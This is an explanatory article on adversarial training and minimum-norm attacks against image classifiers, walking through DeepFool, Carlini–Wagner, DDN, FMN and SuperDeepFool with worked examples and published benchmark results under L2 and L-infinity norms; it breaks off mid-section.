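# Adversarial Training Against Minimum-Norm Attacks, and Its Robustness Under L2 and L-infinity Norms

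## What is a minimum-norm attack, and what is adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network harder to fool. Changing an image's pixels in a way that a person would barely notice can switch a classifier's answer from right to wrong. An input altered like this is called an adversarial example. During adversarial training, the developer repeatedly generates these examples against the current network and trains it to label them correctly.

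An attack is a procedure that finds adversarial examples. A fixed-budget attack sets a maximum size of change, ε (epsilon), and searches within that limit for the change that raises the network's loss the most. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, with no preset limit. Most adversarial training uses a fixed-budget attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). Minimum-norm training uses the smallest successful change instead, and whether this makes the network more robust is an open question.

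NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls all attacks that rely on adversarial examples evasion attacks. It dates early known instances to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to 2004 work on linear spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to construct adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", looked for the smallest perturbation that would move an image into a chosen wrong class. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that this minimum-norm formulation came before the fixed-budget one.

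### Classifiers, losses and margins

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each of $K$ classes it computes a score. These scores, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, are the logits, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the sum. Training also needs a number that measures how wrong the network is on an image with true class $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class:

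$$L(x,y) = \log \sum_{j} e^{f_j(x)} - f_y(x)$$

Suppose there are three classes, the logits are (2, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. The network gives that class a probability of 0.67, and the loss is 0.41.

Cross-entropy does not by itself reveal whether the prediction is right. For that, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use what they call the logit margin loss, the best wrong logit minus the true one:

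$$m(x,y) = \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x) - f_y(x)$$

It is negative when the network is right, and zero or above counts as wrong. In the example it is −1. The decision boundary of the true class is the set of inputs where it equals zero, meaning the true class ties with another for the highest score. If a perturbation moved the logits to (1.5, 1.5, 0), the image would be on that boundary, with a cross-entropy of 0.80. Elsewhere on the boundary, cross-entropy can be anywhere between log 2 and log $K$. An attack that maximises cross-entropy can therefore raise the loss by spreading probability over several wrong classes without any of them overtaking the right one, so its objective differs slightly from misclassification.

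The margin of an input, despite the similar name, is a distance between images, not a difference between scores. For a correctly classified input, it is the distance to the decision boundary, which is also the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Ding and colleagues call that perturbation the "shortest successful perturbation". If the network already misclassifies the input, no change is needed and the margin is zero.

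Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack at a stated ε. The attacks are normally white-box, meaning the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. Few real attackers know this much. The main reason for the assumption, according to NIST, is that it tests a system against the worst-case adversary.

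The experiments repeatedly use three image collections. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The L2 and L-infinity norms

Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values. Its L2 norm is its Euclidean length, and its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value:

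$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

Changing one value by 0.03 and changing every value by 0.03 give the same L-infinity norm, but very different L2 norms.

Both norms only approximate what people can see. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define an adversarial example as an input that still resembles a valid one to a human, and no norm captures that resemblance exactly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observe that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can be robust to changes that large.

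The budgets in the two norms are easy to confuse, since both are small numbers. For a perturbation of $d$ values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The L2 norm reaches the upper limit when every value changes by the same amount, and the lower limit when only one value changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. The usual L-infinity budget on this dataset is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. A perturbation that changes every value by this much has an L2 norm of about 1.74. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3/255 per value when spread evenly. This is the radius of the largest L-infinity ball that fits inside the L2 ball.

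The L2 budget permits some perturbations that the L-infinity budget does not. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 0.5, sixteen times what the L-infinity budget permits. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, and a network can resist one much better than the other.

### The two attack problems

With the notation in place, the two problems look like this:

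$$\textbf{Minimum-norm:}\quad \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta,\,y) \ge 0, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

$$\textbf{Fixed-budget:}\quad \max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d$$

The last condition in each problem keeps the result a valid image. One problem minimizes the size of the perturbation subject to a constraint on the network's error, and the other maximizes the error subject to a constraint on the perturbation's size. Names vary between sources. Liang and colleagues call them the "min-radius form" and the "max-loss form".

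The fixed-budget problem is easier to handle, for a reason that Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, set out. An attack of this kind repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and then repairs any violation of the constraint. The repair is a projection, a move to the nearest permitted point, and for a norm ball it takes one line of code. In L-infinity, the attacker clips every entry of $\delta$ to the range from −ε to ε. In L2, if $\delta$ is too long, the attacker multiplies it by ε divided by its length. Clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1 takes care of the image constraint. (For L2, as Liang and colleagues note, clipping first and shrinking second always gives a permitted point, though not necessarily the nearest one.)

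The minimum-norm problem doesn't allow this kind of repair, because its constraint, that the image be misclassified, depends on the whole network. Projecting onto the set of misclassified images would mean finding the misclassified image nearest to the current one, which is the minimum-norm problem itself. *Min-Distance Attacks* (Chan, 2020), a Purdue University lecture, states as a theorem that under the L2 norm, the minimum-distance attack is the projection of the input onto the misclassified set. Practical minimum-norm attacks therefore approximate the decision boundary, or trade perturbation size against misclassification in some other way.

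A fixed-budget attack may also miss the worst point in the ball, because the loss of a neural network is not a concave function of the image. The minimum-norm problem can be solved exactly only for small networks of certain types, using mixed-integer programming. For other networks, an attack can prove that the network is vulnerable but not that it is robust. If a minimum-norm attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.7, the margin is at most 0.7, but it could be 0.4.

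If attackers could solve both problems exactly, the minimum-norm answer would be the more informative one. A perturbation within ε can fool the network precisely when the margin is no larger than ε, so one distance per image settles the matter for every budget at once. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write robust accuracy in this way, as the share of test images whose smallest successful perturbation $\delta^\star$ is longer than ε:

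$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\|\delta^\star_i\| > \varepsilon\,\big]$$

If a network misclassifies one of four test images and the other three have margins of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1, its clean accuracy is 75%. Its robust accuracy is 50% at ε = 0.5 and 25% at ε = 1. The robustness curve plots these accuracies against ε. Real attacks overestimate the margins, so they also overestimate the curve.

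### A linear example

For a linear classifier, both problems have exact one-line solutions. For example, a two-class classifier has the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with weights $w = (3, 4)$, and the sign of the score decides the class. The input $x_0$ has a score of 10, and we ignore the limits on pixel values. A perturbation $r = (r_1, r_2)$ changes the score by $3r_1 + 4r_2$, so reaching the boundary requires $3r_1 + 4r_2 = -10$. Many perturbations satisfy this equation, and which is smallest depends on the norm.

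In L2, the shortest path to a line is perpendicular to it, which means moving along the weight vector. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the formula

$$r = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w = -\frac{10}{25}\,(3, 4) = (-1.2,\, -1.6)$$

In L-infinity, only the largest change counts, so once one coordinate has moved by some amount the others can move just as far at no extra cost. The best perturbation changes every coordinate equally, each against the sign of its weight:

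$$r = -\frac{f(x_0)}{\|w\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(w) = -\frac{10}{7}\,(1, 1) \approx (-1.43,\, -1.43)$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3 + 4 = 7.

| Perturbation | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, −1.6), nearest in L2 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| (−1.43, −1.43), nearest in L-infinity | 2.02 | 1.43 |

Each perturbation is smaller than the other when measured in its own norm. In general, the distance to the boundary in the L$p$ norm is the score divided by the L$q$ norm of the weights, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. This gives 10/5 = 2 for L2 and 10/7 ≈ 1.43 for L-infinity. L$q$ is the dual norm of L$p$, so L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1. Chan's proof for the L-infinity case uses Hölder's inequality, $|w \cdot r| \le \|w\|_1 \|r\|_\infty$. Reaching the boundary requires $|w \cdot r| = 10$, so $\|r\|_\infty$ must be at least 10/7, and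 the L-infinity perturbation above attains this minimum.

The rule also helps explain why images are so vulnerable to L-infinity attacks. Lecture notes from MIT show that changing every input by ε shifts a linear score by up to ε times the L1 norm of the weights, which tends to be large when there are many inputs. Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01. Changing one pixel value by 8/255 moves the score by 0.0003, but changing all of them by that amount, each in the harmful direction, moves it by 0.96.

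The fixed-budget attack on the same classifier moves in the same direction as the minimum-norm attack, but its length is always ε. *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) describes this length as a free variable that the attacker has to pick. With ε = 1, the score in the example falls from 10 to 5 in L2 and to 3 in L-infinity, and the classifier is still right. With ε = 3, it falls to −5 and −11, well past the boundary. The two attacks differ only in length on a linear classifier, but in a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so they can also differ in direction.

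### PGD training, step by step

The simplest fixed-budget attack on a neural network pretends that the loss is linear around the image. The linear solution then applies directly: the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. PGD repeats the idea with smaller steps of size α, and recomputes the gradient each time:

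$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

$\Pi$ is the projection back into the ε-ball around the original image. L2 attacks use the gradient divided by its length instead of the sign of the gradient.

Mądry and colleagues built the standard form of adversarial training around PGD. They describe the goal as a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

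The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers the average *worst-case* loss. If that loss is small enough for an image, no permitted perturbation fools the network there. In practice, one training update goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point inside its ε-ball.
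3. With the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, take a step of size α that raises the loss, and project back into the ball and the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat step 3 a set number of times.
5. With the perturbed images now fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and take a step that lowers it.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity ε of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255. For MNIST, they used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. With seven attack steps, each training update takes about eight forward-and-backward passes through the network, compared with one in normal training.

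Step 5 needs some justification because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, and the update ignores this. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for continuously differentiable functions, the gradient computed with the worst perturbation held fixed gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, since common components such as ReLU units have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments to address this. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The worst-case loss also fell steadily over training. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the best that a gradient-based attack can do, though it cannot exclude rare, much worse points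 that gradients do not lead to. Liang and colleagues warn that if the inner attack stops far short of the maximum, the weight update can point in a misleading direction.

Adversarial training can fail if the inner attack is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained with single-step FGSM at large ε, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy, 7.9 percentage points higher than with PGD training.

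Minimum-norm training replaces steps 2 to 4 with a search for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The length of the perturbation therefore varies by image, whereas PGD training uses the same ε for all of them. The set of permitted perturbations is fixed in the min-max problem, but in the minimum-norm problem it changes with the weights, because a perturbation must cause misclassification and every weight update moves the boundary. Ding and colleagues point out this difference, and because of it Danskin's theorem does not carry over directly to training on minimum-norm examples.

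## How do minimum-norm attacks find a near-minimal perturbation?

For a linear classifier, a one-line formula gives the smallest perturbation. The decision boundary of a neural network is curved, so attacks approach it step by step, using the gradients of the logits with respect to the pixels. A small example helps to compare them. Suppose a classifier has two classes and two inputs, and its score is

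$$f(x) = 2 - 2x_1 - x_2 - 2x_2^2$$

A positive score means the first class, which is the correct one. The original input is (0, 0), where the score is 2, and the inputs may take any value. The nearest point on the boundary is about (0.352, 0.593), so the L2 margin is 0.690. An attack has to find this point, or one close to it, using only the score and its gradient.

### DeepFool

DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the prediction changes. With two classes, the step from the current point $x_i$ is

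$$r_i = -\frac{f(x_i)}{\|g_i\|_2^2}\, g_i, \qquad \text{where } g_i = \nabla f(x_i)$$

This is the formula for a linear classifier, with the gradient replacing the fixed weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that it is also Newton's method, a standard way to find where a function equals zero, applied to an equation with many unknowns.

With more classes, the attack first has to decide which boundary to aim for. For every wrong class $k$ it estimates a distance, the gap between the two logits divided by the length of that gap's gradient:

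$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x_i) - f_y(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_y(x_i)\|_2}$$

It then steps towards the class with the smallest $d_k$, which need not be the runner-up. Suppose the logits are (2, 1, 0), so the gaps are 1 and 2, and the gradients of those gaps have lengths 1 and 4. The estimated distances are then 1 and 0.5, so the lowest-scoring class is the nearest. This comparison requires a gradient for every class at every step.

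The steps often end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. On average, their attack needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 2.4% for the older method of Szegedy and colleagues and 12% for FGSM. Their attack took 1.1 seconds per image, while the older method took more than 50.

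These attacks need so few steps because networks are close to linear over such short distances. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example and found that it changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

### Two conditions that DeepFool misses

In the example, the gradient at the origin is (−2, −1), and DeepFool's first step leads to (0.8, 0.4). The score there is −0.32, so the attack stops. Its perturbation has length 0.894, 30% longer than necessary.

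Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, explain such results with two conditions that every smallest L2 perturbation $r^*$ meets (leaving aside the limits on pixel values):

1. The perturbed input $x + r^*$ lies on the decision boundary. If it lay beyond the boundary, a shorter perturbation in the same direction would also work.
2. The perturbation is orthogonal to the boundary at that point, so it is parallel to the gradient $\nabla f(x + r^*)$. Otherwise, sliding along the boundary in one direction or the other would bring the point closer to the original input.

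DeepFool's perturbation in the example meets neither condition. It reaches the boundary only when shrunk by 12%, to a length of 0.784. At that point, the absolute cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient is 0.92, compared with 1 at a true minimum. The two are misaligned because the attack set its direction at the origin, and the boundary has a different orientation where the perturbation crosses it.

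DeepFool has the same two faults on real networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues scaled down its perturbations for a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. The share that still fooled the network fell sharply only at around 90% of the original length, which means that DeepFool typically overshoots by about a tenth. The direction was much further off. The average cosine between perturbation and gradient was 0.14 on the ResNet-18, equivalent to an angle of about 82 degrees. It was 0.21 on a larger network, a Wide ResNet, but 0.89 on LeNet, a small, simple network. DeepFool reaches the boundary on all three, but its direction is usually close to right only on LeNet.

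DeepFool's update rule does not correct this. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that DeepFool's steps converge to a boundary point if the starting point is close enough to the boundary and the gradient neither vanishes nor changes too fast, but their proof does not cover the angle. DeepFool stops once the label flips, without comparing its answer with other points on the boundary.

### Carlini and Wagner: a penalty for failing to fool the network

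The Carlini–Wagner attack keeps searching after it has fooled the network. It puts the size of the perturbation and the failure to fool the network into a single objective, and lowers both by gradient descent:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(f_y(x+\delta) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x+\delta),\ 0\Big)$$

The second term is positive while the network classifies the image correctly and zero once another class scores at least as high as the correct one. After that, only the first term has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original. This version is for an attacker who accepts any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner's own version targets a chosen class, and they ran it against every wrong class to find the easiest. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write the perturbed image as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which always stays in that range, and optimise over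 $w$.

Szegedy and colleagues had already used a penalty of this kind, with cross-entropy as the measure of misclassification. Carlini and Wagner compared seven measures and found that cross-entropy was the worst, producing perturbations up to three times as large as the best measure did, because its gradient is tiny around a confidently classified image. They measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, a factor of roughly 500,000. A weight $c$ large enough to move the search away from the original image is then far too large by the end. The difference between logits changes at a steadier rate, so one value of $c$ can work throughout.

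The attacker still has to find that value of $c$, which differs between images. The linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a score of 10 shows why. Moving a distance $t$ straight towards the boundary lowers the score by $5t$, so the objective is $t^2 + c(10 - 5t)$ until the score reaches zero at $t = 2$. Its minimum is at $t = 2.5c$. With $c = 0.4$ the attack stops at a distance of 1, halfway to the boundary, and with any $c$ below 0.8 it stops before reaching the boundary. In general, this threshold is twice the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the gradient. A much larger $c$ would be harmless if the attacker could solve the problem exactly, but it makes the early steps of gradient descent lower the score without limiting the size of the perturbation.

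Rony and colleagues found that the best weight $c$ on MNIST ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, and that adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. The attack therefore runs a binary search over $c$ and repeats the whole optimisation for each candidate. In their experiments, Rony and colleagues used up to nine candidates, with up to 10,000 steps each.

Carlini and Wagner's attack finds smaller perturbations than DeepFool, though how much smaller depends on the experiment. Carlini and Wagner reported a mean L2 norm of 0.17 for their attack on their small CIFAR-10 network, against 0.85 for DeepFool. When Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same architecture with another implementation of DeepFool, the figures were 0.154 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.180 for DeepFool. On a normally trained Wide ResNet, they were 0.134 and 0.509. Both the implementation and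 the network seem to matter, and the effect of the network is consistent with the poor angles that DeepFool produces on larger networks.

ALMA, a 2021 attack by Rony and others, needs no separate search for $c$. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique in constrained optimisation, to adjust the penalty weight during a single run.

### DDN: separating the direction from the norm

DDN, short for Decoupled Direction and Norm, drops the penalty altogether. Rony and colleagues keep the perturbation at a set length ε, look for a better direction at that length, and then adjust the length according to whether the attack is succeeding. One iteration goes as follows:

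1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, scale it to length α, and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the current image fools the network, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If it does not, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the new perturbation to length ε, and clip the pixel values to the valid range.

After the last iteration, the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. Scaling the gradient in step 1 solves the problem that cross-entropy caused for the penalty method, because the gradient's length no longer affects the update.

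Rony and colleagues start with ε = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.05. On the two-input example, the first iteration begins at the origin, where the loss rises fastest in the direction (0.894, 0.447). The network classifies the origin correctly, so the attack increases ε to 1.05. Rescaling the step to this length gives the point (0.939, 0.470), where the score is −0.79. The attack has succeeded, but the perturbation is 50% longer than necessary.

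In the second iteration, the loss at the new point rises fastest in the direction (0.571, 0.821), because the gradient has turned. Adding this step to the perturbation gives (1.510, 1.291). Since the current point fools the network, ε shrinks to 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, and rescaling gives (0.758, 0.648). The score is −1.00. The perturbation has become shorter and the score has still fallen, because the direction has improved. It has turned from 27 to 41 degrees above the first axis, and the true minimum lies at 59 degrees. (The calculation starts each step from the rescaled point, as the paper's description does. Its pseudocode starts from the perturbation before rescaling, which changes the second iteration slightly.)

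Seven more iterations, each shrinking ε, bring the perturbation to (0.334, 0.611), with a length of 0.697, which is 1% above the minimum. The next reduction takes ε to 0.66, below the margin, so the network classifies the perturbed input correctly again and ε has to grow. From here the attack stays near the boundary. A growing step followed by a shrinking one multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so each such pair tests a length 0.25% smaller than the last. The step size α falls gradually to 0.01 over the run, which lets the perturbation's direction settle.

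The number of iterations determines γ. A hundred reductions of 5% take ε from 1 to about 0.006, or 1.5 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. That is small enough for the attack to find an adversarial example that differs from the original by one step in a single pixel value.

Rony and colleagues ran both attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, DDN reached a median L2 norm of 0.133 with 100 gradients per image, and the run took 4.7 seconds. The Carlini–Wagner attack used an average of 36,009 gradients and took about half an hour to reach a median of 0.145. When they limited it to about 100 gradients, its median rose to between 0.154 and 0.162, even after they had tuned its settings for each dataset. On MNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack did slightly better than DDN, with a median of 1.41 against 1.45. On ImageNet, DeepFool had the lowest median of the three, 0.266 against 0.319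 for DDN with 1,000 steps, but it failed on 1.5% of the images.

### FMN: other norms

DDN works only for L2. Its third step always rescales the perturbation to a norm of exactly ε, and Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that this hinders the search for a good direction in other norms. Their attack, FMN, instead projects the perturbation into the ε-ball, which leaves it unchanged if it is already inside.

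FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the difference between logits, and it does not need a starting value for ε. Until it has found an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary by the rule for linear classifiers:

$$\varepsilon_k = \|\delta_{k-1}\|_p + \frac{f_y(x_{k-1}) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x_{k-1})}{\|g\|_q}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the logit difference, and L$q$ is the dual norm of L$p$. In the two-input example under L2, this gives a first value of 2/√5 = 0.894, the length of DeepFool's step. After the first success, FMN multiplies ε by 1 + γ or 1 − γ as DDN does, but caps each reduced ε at the smallest successful norm so far. The factor γ shrinks from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001 over the run, which damps the oscillation around the boundary.

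This helps little under L2. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with the same settings for every image, the median perturbation size was 0.67 for FMN and 0.66 for DDN. Tuning the settings for each image lowered these to 0.61 and 0.64. DDN did better on one robust MNIST network, with 0.79 against FMN's 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN there.

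FMN and DDN both converge quickly. On the PGD-trained network, FMN needed 28 queries to come within 10% of the perturbation size it reached after 1,000. DDN needed 13 queries, and the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 67.

### SuperDeepFool: correcting the angle

SuperDeepFool returns to DeepFool and adds the step that the second condition calls for. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues first run ordinary DeepFool until it finds a misclassified point $\tilde{x}$. They then compute the boundary's normal there, $w = \nabla f_{k}(\tilde{x}) - \nabla f_{y}(\tilde{x})$, where $k$ is the new label, and keep only the part of the perturbation that points along it:

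$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0) \cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

If the result falls back into the correct class, the attack runs DeepFool again from there. If the network still misclassifies it, the attack stops, and a line search shortens the perturbation until it only just succeeds. The attack treats the boundary near $\tilde{x}$ as flat and finds the point on it nearest to the original input.

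In the example, DeepFool returns $\tilde{x}$ = (0.8, 0.4), where the normal is (2, 2.6). The projection gives (0.491, 0.638), which is still misclassified, and the line search reduces this to (0.423, 0.550).

| Perturbation | L2 norm |
|---|---|
| DeepFool, (0.8, 0.4) | 0.894 |
| DeepFool after a line search, (0.702, 0.351) | 0.784 |
| SuperDeepFool before the line search, (0.491, 0.638) | 0.805 |
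| SuperDeepFool after the line search, (0.423, 0.550) | 0.694 |
| True minimum, (0.352, 0.593) | 0.690 |

Shortening alone removes about half of DeepFool's excess. The rest comes from the direction, and one projection corrects nearly all of it.

Repeated projections can undo DeepFool's progress. Each one multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient, so a series of them can shrink the perturbation towards zero. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of alternating the two steps on a small CIFAR-10 network. One DeepFool step followed by three projections gave a median perturbation length of 0.14, only slightly below the 0.15 from DeepFool alone. Three DeepFool steps followed by one projection gave 0.11. Running DeepFool to the boundary before each projection gave 0.10, and this became the standard version.

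It raised the average cosine from 0.14 to 0.72 on the ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on the Wide ResNet. These values are much better but still well below 1. A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees.

### What the attacks cost

The main comparison in *SuperDeepFool* uses a normally trained Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. It includes FAB, a method that moves along the boundary and is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

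| Attack | Median L2 norm | Gradients per image | Running time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | not given |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 1.54 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 734.8 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 2.33 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 1.42 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 1.71 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.48 |

SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool inside its loop, and DeepFool needs a gradient for every class. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues do not say whether their gradient counts include all of these. On CIFAR-10, a full DeepFool step takes about ten gradients, so a count of 25 would cover only two or three steps. On ImageNet, a full step would take about 1,000, yet the reported counts are 23 for DeepFool and 37 for SuperDeepFool. The ImageNet counts therefore cannot include a separate gradient for every class. Either the software compared only a few likely classes, or it counted all the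 class gradients in a step as one.

Running times support the claim that SuperDeepFool is faster, and they don't depend on how gradients are counted. SuperDeepFool took about a third as long as 100 steps of DDN on the normally trained network, and about a quarter as long on an adversarially trained one. If it had really computed 250 gradients rather than 25, it should have been slower than DDN, unless the hardware computed the gradients for different classes in parallel.

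However, the experimenters chose to give the rival attacks 100 gradients, and DDN and FMN can get close to their final answers with far fewer. The table shows that SuperDeepFool needs several times fewer gradients than DDN run for 100 steps, but not how it compares with DDN run for 25.

Its advantage in perturbation size is also small and varies between networks. Without the line search, SuperDeepFool's perturbation size on the normally trained Wide ResNet was 0.10, the same as ALMA's. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, it found the smallest perturbations on one, tied with DDN on another, and came second to ALMA on the third, with 0.73 against 0.71. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, SuperDeepFool reached 0.80 with 49 gradients, and FAB reached 0.81 with 900. ALMA found smaller perturbations on a robust MNIST network, with 1.26 against 1.37, but used 1,000 gradients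 to SuperDeepFool's 52. With only 100 iterations on that network, ALMA's median was four times as large.

DDN did well and DeepFool did poorly in *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Rony is also the first author of DDN, so the test is independent of SuperDeepFool but not of DDN. *AttackBench* scored each attack by how close its robustness curve came to the best curve that all the attacks produced together. DDN ranked first under L2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a score of 92.9% on CIFAR-10. DeepFool was among the five worst, scoring 41% with 255 backward passes in one software library and 32% with 1,341 in another. These counts are far above the 14 gradients in the table, partly because the test included robust networks. *AttackBench* did not test SuperDeepFool, so the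 evidence for SuperDeepFool's lead comes from the paper that introduced it.

### L-infinity versions

DeepFool adapts easily to L-infinity. At each step, it uses the L-infinity rule for linear classifiers instead of the L2 rule, both to choose which class to move toward and to compute the perturbation.

Penalty methods have more trouble with the L-infinity norm because it depends only on the largest change, so its gradient acts on only one pixel value. Suppose two values have changed by 0.5 and 0.499. Gradient descent lowers the first while the misclassification term raises the second, and the next step does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner found that the search oscillates in this way and makes almost no progress. They therefore penalise every change above a threshold τ, and multiply τ by 0.9 each time all the changes are below it. Even so, their mean perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.0092, larger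 than the 0.0078 reached by an iterated version of FGSM run at many values of ε to find the smallest that worked.

FMN needs only the L-infinity projection and larger steps to work under L-infinity. The attack scales its gradient to a fixed L2 length, and a step of length 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore start with step lengths from 10 to 1,000, rather than the 1 to 10 they use for L2. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, FMN's median perturbation size was 0.034 with the same settings for all images, compared with 0.038 for FAB.

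These medians are probably still too high. Pintor and colleagues cite 44% as the best available estimate of that network's robust accuracy at 8/255, or 0.031. Stronger attacks can thus fool it on more than half of the images within that distance, so the true median must be below 0.031.

Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, call L-infinity one of the most problematic cases for the basic FMN. They used an automatic search to choose the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule for each of nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. On the 100 images used for tuning, the best combination gave an average robust accuracy of 64% at 8/255, equal to AutoAttack's. The choice of loss mattered most. Every combination with the logit difference gave an average between 64% and 68%, while those with cross-entropy all gave 83% or more, which would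 have greatly overestimated the networks' robustness.

For SuperDeepFool, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues change the projection to

$$x \leftarrow x_0 + \frac{(\tilde{x} - x_0) \cdot w}{\|w\|_1}\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$$

This is the nearest point in L-infinity on the flat surface through $\tilde{x}$. If every DeepFool step moved each pixel value in the direction that $w$ indicates, the formula returns $\tilde{x}$ itself, so the projection helps only where the gradient has changed sign along the way. They tested this version on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, one from Mądry and colleagues and one that Rony and colleagues trained with DDN:

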